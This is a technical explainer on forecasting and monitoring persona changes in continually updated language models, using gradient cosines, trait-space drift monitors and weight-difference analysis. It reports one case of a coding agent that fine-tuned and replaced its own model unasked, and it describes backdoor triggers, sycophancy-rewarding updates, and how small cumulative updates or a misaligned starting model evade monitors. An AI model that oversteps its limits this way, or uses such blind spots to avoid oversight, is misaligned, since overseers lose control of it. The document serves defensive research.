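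The match is only rough because a cosine ignores the strength of each push. Take three tokens and the direction (0.6, 0.8):

| Token | Push on the activation | Push along the trait | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| 2 | (−0.3, −0.4) | −0.5 | −1.00 |
| 3 | (4, −3) | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The pushes add up to 1.5 toward the trait, but the average cosine is about −0.04, because the weak push at token 2 counts as much as the strong one at token 1. In 44 comparisons, the average cosine changed sign close to the strength at which the loss was lowest, with a median gap of 0.18 in ε. The difference between the sum and the average cosine should therefore matter mainly for readings near zero.

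Real readings are near zero. The data that made Qwen evil gave a reading of only 0.0122, while two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, positive or negative. A single token's reading is therefore almost uninformative, and the signal appears only after averaging over many tokens.

### Two protections and their readings

The first protection is Chen and colleagues' preventative steering, in which the operator adds εv to the activations at one layer throughout training and stops afterwards. The second, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the trait, and omits it when the model is deployed. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes both as "explaining away" the trait. If the vector or the prompt already makes malicious answers likely, training on them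 changes the weights less.

Either method can block almost all learning if the operator makes it strong enough, so a fair comparison has to match their strengths. Grant and colleagues put the "evil" answers into capital letters and looked for settings at which the model still learned roughly half of this harmless habit. They settled on ε = 2 for steering and, for prompting, a random choice among three malicious instructions for each example. They then trained on the original data with these settings:

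| Added during training | Gradient cosine before training | Evil score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.0122 | 91.7 |
| Evil vector | −0.0214 | 33.3 |
| Malicious prompts | 0.0023 | 31.6 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 | about 87 |

Steering with the evil vector reversed training's push toward evil, and malicious prompts removed most of it. Neutral prompts did neither and hardly protected the model. A random vector of the same length as the evil vector also failed to protect the model, which still scored 98% as high as it did with no defense. Training pushes back against any added vector, but before the random vector was added, there was no push along its direction to reverse.

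These readings describe how the gradient pushes on the activations. To test whether the activations move accordingly, Grant and colleagues took one training step on each of 100 "evil" texts and measured the change at layer 20. Steering turned that change away from the evil direction for every text, and the malicious prompts did so for 93% of them. Because the test measured each change on the same text used for the training step, it doesn't show how the change carries over to other texts.

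### Forecasting which vector protects against which trait

A better test of prediction is whether a vector for one trait can protect against data that teach another. Grant and colleagues added the evil vector and the sycophancy vector to the original model one at a time and computed the gradient cosine along both trait directions.

At ε = 5, the evil vector produced strongly negative readings along both directions, reaching −0.037 or lower. It should therefore protect against both kinds of data. The sycophancy vector produced a reading of −0.044 along its own direction, but on the "evil" data the reading along the evil direction stayed positive at layer 20, at 0.007. It should therefore protect against sycophantic data but not against "evil" data. Training gave these scores for the trait in the data:

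| Training data | Vector added | Strength ε | Trait score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evil | None | – | 91.7 |
| Evil | Evil | 1.5 | 44.5 |
| Evil | Sycophancy | 5 | 81.4 |
| Sycophantic | None | – | 94.1 |
| Sycophantic | Sycophancy | 1.5 | 56.2 |
| Sycophantic | Evil | 1.5 | 80.6 |
| Sycophantic | Evil | 5 | 59.2 |

The forecast was right in all four combinations. The two vectors have similar lengths, so their size doesn't explain the asymmetry. But two of the four results were easy to predict, because training counteracts any added vector along that vector's own direction. The two cross-trait results are better evidence, though one of them is modest, because the evil vector needed more than three times the strength to protect against sycophancy about as well as the sycophancy vector did.

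Grant and colleagues then tried the method on Qwen3-4B, with data that teach the model to talk like a pirate and data that teach it to hallucinate (to state invented facts). Here they averaged the gradient over tokens before taking the cosine, which gives much larger numbers. For the pirate data, steering changed the reading from 0.1947 to −0.1406, and it cut the pirate score after training from 95.2 to 2.5. For the hallucination data, the reading was already −0.1406 without any protection, so steering had no push toward the trait to reverse. As expected, it failed, and the score stayed at 98.5 compared with 99.2. (The repeated −0.1406 may be a coincidence or a copying error, but the hallucination reading was negative at all five layers they tested.)

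The hallucination result was a success for forecasting the protection, but it was badly wrong about what the data would do. The reading was clearly negative, which should have meant that the data were safe, yet training on them raised the hallucination score to 99.2.

### Forcing the sign

The gradient cosine could also be a by-product of learning the trait, with no role in causing it. Grant and colleagues tested this by changing the gradient during training. At every layer and every token, they took the push g = −∂L/∂h and its component s = g·v along the evil direction, with v scaled to length one. They then replaced g in one of three ways:

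- Push away from the trait: g − sv − |s|v
- Push toward the trait: g − sv + |s|v
- Remove the component: g − sv

For the push (2, 1) in the earlier example, s is 2. Removing the component leaves (0.8, −0.6), and forcing it away from the trait gives (−0.4, −2.2). One pass through the "evil" data gave these evil scores:

| Protection | Unchanged | Forced away | Forced toward | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
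| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Preventative steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the component away from evil almost completely prevented the model from becoming evil. Forcing it toward evil overrode both protections and made the model evil even when the training data were harmless, with a score of 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect on the unprotected model, so the direction of the change can determine the trait.

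But the last column matters more for a forecast. Without protection, removing the component entirely left the evil score practically unchanged, at 89.6. The data can evidently teach the trait through other directions, so a reading of zero does not guarantee safety. Inoculation prompting worked equally well without the component, so its protection doesn't depend on the small shift that the cosine detects. The protection from steering depends on that shift only in part.

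The forced push is also much stronger than anything in ordinary training, where the pushes at different tokens largely cancel. Pushing toward evil on the "evil" data lowered the judge's coherence rating from 89.4 to 31.0, and pushing away from evil for three passes instead of one made the model output gibberish. The experiment shows that a consistent push can cause the trait, but it gives little evidence of how much an average reading of 0.0122 contributes.

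### Missed traits and misleading sizes

For use as an alarm, the relevant numbers are the readings without any protection, compared with what training then did. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Grant and colleagues give them for seven traits:

| Trait taught by the data | Reading before training | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pirate speech | 0.0233 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
| Evil | 0.0122 | 0.0 | 91.6 |
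| Hallucination | 0.0090 | 20.4 | 99.3 |
| Optimism | 0.0062 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Capital letters | 0.0055 | 0.0 | 97.8 |
| Answering in Spanish | 0.0011 | 1.2 | 79.2 |
| Sycophancy | −0.0013 | 1.6 | 94.2 |

Adding the three other models trained on "evil" data and the two further traits on Qwen3-4B brings the total to twelve cases in which training strengthened the trait. An alarm triggered by any positive reading would have caught ten of them, missing sycophancy on Qwen2.5-7B and hallucination on Qwen3-4B. The sycophancy miss is serious because sycophancy is among the traits an agent is most likely to learn from its users.

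The result of ten out of twelve may also overstate how well the alarm works, because all twelve datasets were meant to teach the trait. Without a comparable set of harmless data, the false alarm rate is unknown. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms would cause more misses. At 0.005, for instance, the alarm would also miss the "evil" data on Llama-3.1-8B, which gave a reading of 0.0034 and an evil score of 90.9. Even adding neutral prompts moved the reading on Qwen by 0.0023, which is more than the reading for Spanish.

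The size of a reading is also a poor guide to how much the model will change. The Spanish data had a far lower reading than the pirate data but changed the model almost as much. Among the protections, a larger shift in the reading didn't always mean better protection. On Llama, steering shifted the gradient cosine by −0.0680 and left an evil score of 55.8, while a single malicious prompt shifted it by only −0.0098 and left a score of 0.9.

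Hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest counterexample. Steering at ε = 9 shifted the reading by −0.0526, well past zero, but the score after training fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in three models, with hallucination scores still between 70.0 and 94.6 at ε = 3. The vector had a much larger effect on refusals. On HarmBench, a test of compliance with harmful requests, attack success after training on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% without steering to 4.4% with it.

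Each of those results comes from a single run, but they suggest that the hallucination vector measures more than hallucination. When a model invents facts instead of admitting ignorance, it also attempts an answer, so the vector may include a general willingness to answer. If so, the cosine could correctly measure the push along a direction that doesn't represent the trait very well.

Sometimes the vector doesn't represent the trait. Qwen3-4B refused to play an evil assistant so consistently that none of its 1,000 answers passed the judge, and the resulting direction only separated refusals from normal answers. Grant and colleagues got a working vector by running Qwen3-4B on evil answers written by Qwen2.5-14B. An operator with a well-behaved agent may have the same problem and should check that steering with the vector produces the trait before relying on any reading.

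### An alarm before each update

The gradient cosine takes fairly little compute. It requires one forward and one backward pass over a few hundred texts, and the backward pass can stop at the chosen layer. The same gradient works for every trait, so each additional trait requires only another cosine. Grant and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on one H100 chip for three passes through 4,681 examples. At that rate, one pass over 200 texts would take about 13 seconds.

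For a small model, though, training an adapter and testing it doesn't take long either. Their roughly 450 training runs took about 20 minutes each on average, including evaluation, so an operator who updates an agent of this size overnight can simply try the update and discard it if it fails. The alarm would save more time with a large model, or when the operator has to choose among many candidate batches. It requires access to the weights and enough memory for a backward pass, so a company that rents its model through a text-only interface can't use it.

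The operator could also avoid the backward pass by running the texts twice, with a little of the persona vector added in one run and subtracted in the other, and comparing the losses. Grant and colleagues found that the slope measured this way had a correlation of at least 0.999 with the summed gradient. This method also gives strong pushes their proper weight, but it takes two forward passes for every trait.

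Agents that learn by reinforcement learning need a different loss. The gradients of the ordinary next-token loss average to roughly zero on text the model has just sampled, as projection difference does. The operator would therefore again have to weight each transcript by its reward relative to the average. A cosine would discard the size of those weights, so the plain projection of the gradient is better. Grant and colleagues tested only training on fixed responses, and whether the forecast works with rewards is an open question.

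A negative reading is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the data would leave the model harmless or that the model already has the trait. As the unprotected Qwen model became evil, its reading on the same data fell from 0.0122 to −0.0041, because it no longer assigned malicious text a low probability. In a separate test, a model that already scored 34.3 for evil gave a reading of −0.0039 on the data that had made it evil, and another round of training left it at 30.3. The reading correctly indicated that the trait wouldn't grow much further. But the cosine alone can't distinguish the two cases, so the alarm must be paired with a test of the agent's current behaviour.

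Saved memories can also lower the reading if the operator keeps a retrieved instruction, such as the one to accept the user's figures, in the prompt during training. The instruction would probably act as an accidental inoculation prompt. It would make the deferential answers more probable under the model, so the reading would fall, and the agent might seem unchanged when tested without the instruction.

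The agent could still have learned the behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models protected in this way against the effects of insecure code behaved well by default, but a system prompt as short as "You are evil" brought the misalignment back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that the trigger could look harmless. Protected models gave misaligned answers in 6% of cases, compared with 11% for unprotected ones, and a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless character raised the rate significantly.

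An operator should therefore take the reading once with the memory in the prompt and once without it. A much higher reading without it would mean the memory is masking part of the data's effect. Finding the contexts that might bring the behaviour back is harder, but *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible method. In Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, a suppressed behaviour returned more strongly when a prompt put the model in an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted the return better than similarity of wording, although the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours.

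## Whether the forecast survives repeated weight updates

The forecasts described so far cover a single update, but an agent that trains every night goes through hundreds. Its operator would like to choose trait directions and thresholds once, at deployment, and keep using them. The evidence suggests that the directions remain fairly reliable but the thresholds don't. The same reading can accompany very different behaviour after a change in the training method, the length of training or the starting model.

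### How a model changes in use

Most language models don't learn from use. Developers train them in large stages before release, and telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights (Transformer, *Teaching AI to learn*). One obstacle to learning from use is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model knew. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys remedies, such as mixing old examples into each new round of training.

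Some companies sell model updates based on use. In January, Datawizz (2026) announced a product that turns a customer's logs into training data. Its press release gives the example of a support agent: staff edits to the agent's suggested replies become preference pairs, and reopened tickets count as failures. Each update must pass tests on current traffic before release, and the customer decides how often to train. The process is a series of ordinary fine-tuning runs, much like MetaClaw's. An agent that tells people what they want to hear may well get fewer reopened tickets, so these signals could reward sycophancy a little with each update.

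A model can also write its own training data. SEAL, a method from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025), trains a model to do this well. The model writes a "self-edit", which contains training text and sometimes settings for the training run. A program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, tests the result, and uses the test score as the reward. On questions about passages that the model could no longer see, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the self-written data worked better than data from GPT-4.1. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes the same loop with Qwen3-8B. SEAL rewards only task performance, so nothing in the loop discourages a change of character. But the self-edit is text, so an operator can score it before the training run.

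When a model edits its weights directly, there is no training text from which to compute projection difference or the gradient cosine, so the operator can only examine the weight change or the changed model. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model examines its own right and wrong answers to maths problems and writes a program that builds a low-rank change to its weights, without a gradient step. The system merges the best edit, and the edited model writes the next one, for five generations. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports repeated self-editing in an agent that acts in an environment. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such edit made a model 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 new maths problems, although The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*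 (2026) found no independent replication by late November.

Weight updates can be unplanned. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task fine-tuned and replaced its own model without being told to.

### A monitor that reads the changed model

Trait-space monitoring, the method of Nghiem and colleagues, requires only the changed model and a record of the original. It uses seven directions, which represent honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they combine 30 questions with five system prompts that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite. The direction d is the difference in mean activation between the two sets of prompts, scaled to length one. They compute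 all seven directions from the original model and never change them.

At each checkpoint they run 115 neutral prompts through the model. Typical ones ask how a neural network learns, what to do about loneliness, or what music the model likes. They average the activations at the last token of each prompt. If h₀ is this average for the original model and hₖ the average at checkpoint k, the drift along trait t is

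Δsₜ = (hₖ − h₀)·dₜ

The seven drifts form the drift vector. Nghiem and colleagues divide this vector by the length of h₀ because activation sizes differ about 80-fold between the models they tested.

A regressor, which is a function fitted to past cases, then turns the seven numbers into an estimated rate of misaligned answers. The regressor is a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. Each model has its own regressor, fitted on 156 checkpoints from training on insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths problems, and a mostly harmless mixture that includes some compliance with harmful requests. The alarm goes off when the estimate exceeds 6%.

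The 468 test checkpoints came from three other datasets. All five of the monitor's false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so they could count as early warnings. Nghiem and colleagues gave the same task to monitors that read other signals:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
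| Main axis of drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector in this comparison follows the method of Chen, Arditi and colleagues. It caught nearly as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven directions but raised 64 false alarms, compared with 5 for the directions. With a random forest instead of the simpler linear regressor, its false alarm rate fell to 8.4%, but it missed 14.7% of the dangerous checkpoints. A single persona vector carries a lot of information about misalignment, but an operator who relied on it here would have had to investigate a quarter of the safe checkpoints or accept many more misses.

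Adding more directions doesn't necessarily improve the monitor. The honesty direction alone missed only 2.8%, while seven directions for traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9%. Sycophancy was among the three least useful traits in each of the three models where the ranking was informative. The monitor estimates the rate of broadly misaligned answers, so it might not detect an agent that became more sycophantic without becoming malicious.

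The monitor is run after each update, so it can't warn of a change before the update, and it detects the change only slightly before it shows in behaviour. In the 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the behavioural crossover in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4, with an average lead of 0.4 training steps. The timing of the crossover is uncertain because the behavioural test has only 72 questions, so going from four misaligned answers to five is enough to cross the 6% threshold. The monitor's main advantage is that it takes less compute. It needs 115 short forward passes, whereas the behavioural test needs 72 full answers and two judge calls for each.

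### When the threshold stops working

Harmless training can move a model in the same direction as harmful training. To measure this, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of stories that endorse reckless sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for every prompt. Llama drifted 72% as far on the safe stories as on the reckless ones, and Qwen drifted 65% as far. Yet after training on the safe stories, no model gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time. The seven-direction monitor mostly distinguished the harmful training from the harmless, with a 6.2% miss rate and a 0.9% false-alarm rate. But for Qwen it missed four of only eight dangerous checkpoints, all of them near the 6% threshold.

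Longer training makes the problem worse. Over 626 steps on Alpaca, the models stayed safe but drifted so far that an alarm based on the main axis alone flagged about 69% of their checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues fixed this by adding the number of training steps and the drift per step to the regressor's inputs, and a long harmless run to its calibration data. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in a 626-step run on risky financial advice. On Alpaca, it raised no false alarms for three models and flagged 2.8% of Gemma's checkpoints. Adding all seven directions to the inputs made it less reliable, and one version flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints. An agent that trains nightly would pass 626 steps fairly soon, and the experiment doesn't show what happens after that.

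Whether the forecast holds up also depends on the training method. With LoRA, drift along the main axis builds up over about 60 steps. With full fine-tuning, it levels off by step 10, so its size no longer shows how far misalignment has progressed. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed 21.7% of the dangerous checkpoints from full fine-tuning. They still ranked checkpoints well (AUC 0.931), but their estimates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but finding that threshold required the test results, which an operator wouldn't have.

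The worst failure came with models that were already misaligned at the start. A monitor calibrated on a clean starting model never went off for them, at any threshold, probably because the drift vector measures only how far a model has moved, so a misaligned starting point counts as zero. Recalibrating helped only partly. When the cutoff for counting a model as dangerous was 15% misaligned answers or lower, the new monitor flagged every safe checkpoint. The best compromise was a cutoff of 22%, but the monitor still missed 21% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 10% of the safe ones. If an operator updates an agent repeatedly and treats each approved version as the new starting point, one missed bad update can therefore disable the alarm for all later ones.

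Replacing the base model also calls for recalibration. Monitors fitted on the 7–9-billion-parameter models transferred well to Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, but missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model of the same size. Refitting them on the Qwen model's runs reduced the share missed to 16.4%.

Recalibration requires many training runs, some of which must produce a dangerous model. The original calibration took twelve runs per model, and the 156 checkpoints needed 11,232 answers from the behavioural test. When Nghiem and colleagues withheld all the bad-advice datasets and the reckless sports stories, Llama's monitor had three dangerous checkpoints left to learn from, and Qwen's and Gemma's had none. All three monitors missed every dangerous checkpoint. To recalibrate for the current version of an agent, an operator therefore has to make misaligned copies of it on purpose,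 which few would do every night.

### Directions last longer than thresholds

The directions themselves worked well in all these tests. On the dangerous datasets, the drift from full fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 with the drift from LoRA, even though the threshold no longer worked. Similarly, when GPT-4.1 reworded the prompts used to compute the seven directions, the AUC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but the share of missed checkpoints rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

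The persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted early in OLMo-3's pretraining still steered the model after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were qualitatively similar. An agent's own updates are tiny compared with pretraining, so a few nights of LoRA training are unlikely to make a persona vector useless.

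But steering tests a different property from the one a threshold depends on. It shows that a push along the vector still strengthens the trait. A threshold also assumes that a given projection goes with a given amount of behaviour, and there are three reasons to doubt that this stays true:

- The scale of activations varies substantially over pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to express each push as a fraction of the current activation size to make checkpoints comparable. A threshold in raw units would have lost its meaning.
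- The response to a push changes. After preference training, the same vectors produced less evil and less sycophancy than before it, so a threshold set earlier would have been too strict.
- The direction turns. With a cosine of 0.3 between the earliest and final vectors, a movement of 1.0 along the final direction registers as only 0.3 on the early one. An alarm set at 1.0 on the early vector would then wait for a movement of 3.3.

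The vector also turned gradually. Neighbouring checkpoints had very similar vectors throughout, so an operator who compared each vector only with the previous one would have missed the large difference between the first and last.

Scores computed from data also depend on the current model, as Reddy and colleagues' results for insecure code showed, so an operator has to recompute them after every update. A threshold fitted to the old scores may not work for the new ones.

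### Reading the weight change itself

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, avoid having to name a trait in advance by starting from the weight change. They subtract the original weight matrix from the new one and split the difference into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern v and produces an output along one direction u, with strength σ. The parts are ordered by strength, so the first few should correspond to the main things the model has learned. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 parts from each of the two matrices in every layer that write the results of the attention and feed-forward blocks into the residual stream. While the model runs on normal traffic, they record the range of cosines between its activations and each of these directions. They then flag any input with a cosine outside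 the recorded range.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered answers, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the normal traffic.

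Checking for behaviour outside the normal range can catch a backdoor, because its trigger is rare, but it would miss a character change such as sycophancy. A sycophantic agent is sycophantic in ordinary conversations, so its new behaviour would help define the normal range. Inspecting the directions is more promising. Zhong and Raghunathan had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations with the highest and lowest cosines for each direction, which suggested that Qwen 2.5 had learned to use emoji. In a follow-up test, Qwen used them in 50% of suitable answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. However, political content made up roughly 2–4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data and produced no direction, so the absence of a direction doesn't prove that the model learned nothing.

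Frequent updates make the normal range hard to establish, because each ΔW produces new directions and so needs its own range. With t directions and n inputs, the false alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most roughly 2t/n. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, t is 1,120, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes about 224,000 inputs. An agent that updates nightly would rarely see that many before the next update, although the actual rate may fall faster than this limit as inputs accumulate.

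The choice of matrices also matters. The adapters in Nghiem and colleagues' experiments change only the query and value matrices in the attention block, so ΔW would be exactly zero in the two matrices that Zhong and Raghunathan read.

Every weight update has a ΔW, including edits that a model writes without training data. An operator could take the cosine between each strong singular vector u of ΔW and the agent's persona vectors before deploying the new weights. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this, but it would give some indication of character change when there is no training data from which to compute projection difference.

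### Thirty small updates

A change that arrives in small steps can go undetected even if the direction and threshold stay stable. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the model started with a projection of 2.6 on the sycophancy direction, and sycophantic responses averaged 6.2. Suppose the agent trains every night and its users slightly prefer agreement, so each update raises the projection by 0.12 on average. Harmless updates also move it up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The operator rejects any update that raises the projection by more than three standard deviations, or 0.45.

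Random shifts partly cancel. After n updates, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.15√n, so an equally strict limit on the total is 0.45√n. On the average path, the readings would be:

| Updates | Latest shift (limit 0.45) | Total shift | Limit on the total | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 2.72 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1.01 | 3.20 |
| 14 | 0.12 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 4.28 |
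| 15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 4.40 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 3.60 | 2.46 | 6.20 |

Without the random shifts, every update stays well below the per-update limit of 0.45, yet after thirty updates the agent's projection equals the average for sycophantic responses. The limit on total change detects this at update 15, when the projection is halfway to that average. With the random shifts included, the chance that any of the thirty updates exceeds 0.45 is only about one in three, and rejecting that update would undo only one night's change. Lowering the per-update limit to 0.12 wouldn't help much, because about 21% of harmless updates would exceed it.

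The calculation requires a fixed reference. The nightly shifts add up to the total only if the operator measures all of them along the same direction, and the operator needs the first reading to see that total. Zhang and Li's system accepts an edit if it beats the current model on a set of test problems. That is sensible for accuracy, but a trait check that compared each update only with the current model would miss the drift from earlier updates. Projection difference has the same flaw. The reply that agreed with a wrong sum scored 3.0 because its projection was 4.2 and that of the model's own answer was 1.2. Once the agent has drifted until its own answer has a projection of 3.9, the same reply scores 0.3 and looks harmless. The operator should therefore also score new data against the original model's answers.

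Reusing a check can weaken it too. Over Zhang and Li's five generations, accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points on the problems used to decide which edits to keep, but by only 1.45 points on problems the system never used. Similarly, if an operator tries several versions of an update and keeps one that passes the trait check, the readings will probably make the agent's behaviour look better than it is. The check on the total should use prompts that were not used to choose the updates.

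The limit on the total also assumes, too optimistically, that harmless shifts are random. The Alpaca runs suggest that ordinary training can push a model steadily in one direction, which would eventually set off the alarm without any change in character. A behavioural test at that point would show whether the agent's character had changed. If it had not, the operator could recalibrate then instead of on a fixed schedule.

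Another option is to avoid accumulating updates. In Fan, Liu and colleagues' experiments, every editing session starts from the original weights, so the edits never stack. An operator could do something similar with training data by keeping every approved transcript and retraining the original model on the whole collection each time. Each new version would then be one update away from the model used for calibration, and a score for the whole collection would measure the total push toward a trait. But the training runs would get longer as the collection grew, and longer training alone was enough to throw off the threshold in Nghiem and colleagues' tests.

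## Scoring a memory entry before the agent keeps it

A saved memory changes an agent's behaviour without training, so the operator has no loss or gradient to measure. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor compares two versions of a model on the same prompts. The projection still works for a memory if the operator runs one model on the same prompts with and without the memory, then projects the difference in activations onto a trait direction.

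No published study appears to have done this from start to finish with memories that an agent wrote for itself. The procedure is therefore a proposal, although researchers have tested most of its parts separately. Among the closest existing work, *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) surveys systems that verify a change to an agent's persona before saving it. That is the right time to make a forecast, but verifying the evidence for a change doesn't measure its effect on the model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces the circuits inside the model that store and retrieve memories, but it diagnoses lost facts rather than changes in character.

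### What a memory describes and what it does

Projecting an entry's own text onto a trait direction mostly measures who or what the text portrays, though it would be the quickest way to score the entry and is how the vector filter scores training data. A villain's lines project onto villainous traits even though the model is only reading them. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) projected the dialogue of fictional heroes and villains onto trait directions and compared the results with people's ratings of the characters. In the examples it plots, the correlations range from 0.50 to 0.73.

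Suppose an agent that handles office email wants to save two notes. All the numbers here are invented:

| Memory entry | Cruelty projection of the entry's own text | Change in cruelty projection on other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The user's manager humiliated a colleague in front of the team. The user wants to report it." | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| "Message people every hour until they agree." | 1.4 | 1.6 |

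A filter that reads only the entry's text would delete the note about the manager because it describes cruelty, although if anything that note gives the agent a reason to be considerate. The filter would keep the note about messaging, which is dull but would lead an agent that followed it to harass people. The forecast therefore has to be based on how an entry changes the agent's responses to prompts on other topics.

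### How far context moves a projection

Context can shift projections a lot. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* ran 2,940 simulated conversations between Gemma-2-27B-it and users who had contrasting personalities, such as ironic and diplomatic. The model took on the user's style without being told to. Projections onto the main axes of trait space differed between the contrasting users by 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the projections are normally distributed, even a difference of 3.4 means a random conversation from the higher group would project above a random one from the lower group about 99% of the time. Text features and a language-model judge also detected the change in style.

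A single memory should have a smaller effect, because these simulated users showed their personality throughout the conversation. The topic also explained 53–64% of the variance in trait space when the users were neutral. An operator who compared yesterday's conversations with today's could therefore mistake a change of topic for a change of character, so the comparison needs the same prompts on both sides.

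Recent text also strongly influences the model's responses. In *The Assistant Axis*, an embedding of the user's latest message (a list of numbers representing its meaning) predicted 53–77% of the variance in where the model's next response fell along one axis. What the user has just written can therefore offset the effect of a memory loaded at the start of a session.

Behavioural evidence suggests that memories can change an agent's character. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) gave ordinary agents the accumulated memories of an agent with an authoritarian persona. The memories alone shifted the agents' results on a battery of personality tests. The experiment didn't measure activations, so it doesn't show whether a projection would have predicted the shift.

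### Context as a temporary weight change

There is also a mathematical link between memories and weight updates. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that a small weight change can exactly replace a piece of context. Take one token of a prompt. Let a be the output of the attention layer at that token without the memory, and aₘ the output with it. The next part of the network multiplies this output by a weight matrix W. The smallest change to W that reproduces the memory's effect is

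ΔW = W(aₘ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

This works because (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(aₘ − a) = Waₘ. ΔW has rank one, so it resembles the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Real transformer blocks also need a second adjustment because they add the attention output back to the residual stream. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the original result to any token and any block. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extend it to current designs such as Gemma and Llama in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. They removed the prompt from small Gemma models, changed the weights instead, and got almost the same output.

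But they had to recompute the weight change, ΔW, for every new token. A two-dimensional example shows why. Let W be the identity matrix, and suppose that at one token the memory changes the attention output from (2, 0) to (2, 1). The formula gives a ΔW whose only nonzero entry is 0.5, which adds half the first coordinate to the second. At another token, where the output without the memory is (0, 3), this ΔW changes nothing, even if the memory has a large effect there.

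So the theorem doesn't prove that a memory acts like fine-tuning, which applies the same weight change to every token. Dherin and colleagues also show that the changes from successive context tokens have the form of gradient descent, but they point out that any series of added updates can be written that way. They do recover one actual step of gradient descent on a regression problem, using special weights and a simplified form of attention. The practical obstacle to forecasting with ΔW is that computing it requires running the model with the memory in place, and by then the operator can already read the difference in activations. The theory does give a reason to use many different probe prompts, since the effect on one token may be a poor predictor of the effect on another.

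### From entry to score

The proposed procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose about 100 probe prompts and keep them fixed. Some should tempt the agent toward the trait, and others should resemble its everyday tasks.
2. Write several neutral entries of the same length and format as the new one, about ordinary matters in the same line of work.
3. Put the new entry where the agent would load it, run the model on each probe, and record the activation at the last token of the prompt. Do the same with each neutral entry in its place.
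4. For each probe, subtract the average activation with the neutral entries from the activation with the new one, and project the difference onto each trait direction.
5. Average the results over the probes, but also keep the individual readings.
6. Convert the average into an expected change in trait score, using a relation fitted on earlier entries.
7. Weight the readings by the chance that the agent will retrieve the entry.
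8. Repeat the measurement with the whole memory store in place.

The trait direction has to come from the same token position and layer as the readings. The operator therefore needs directions computed at the last token of the prompt, like those of Nghiem and colleagues, instead of ordinary persona vectors.

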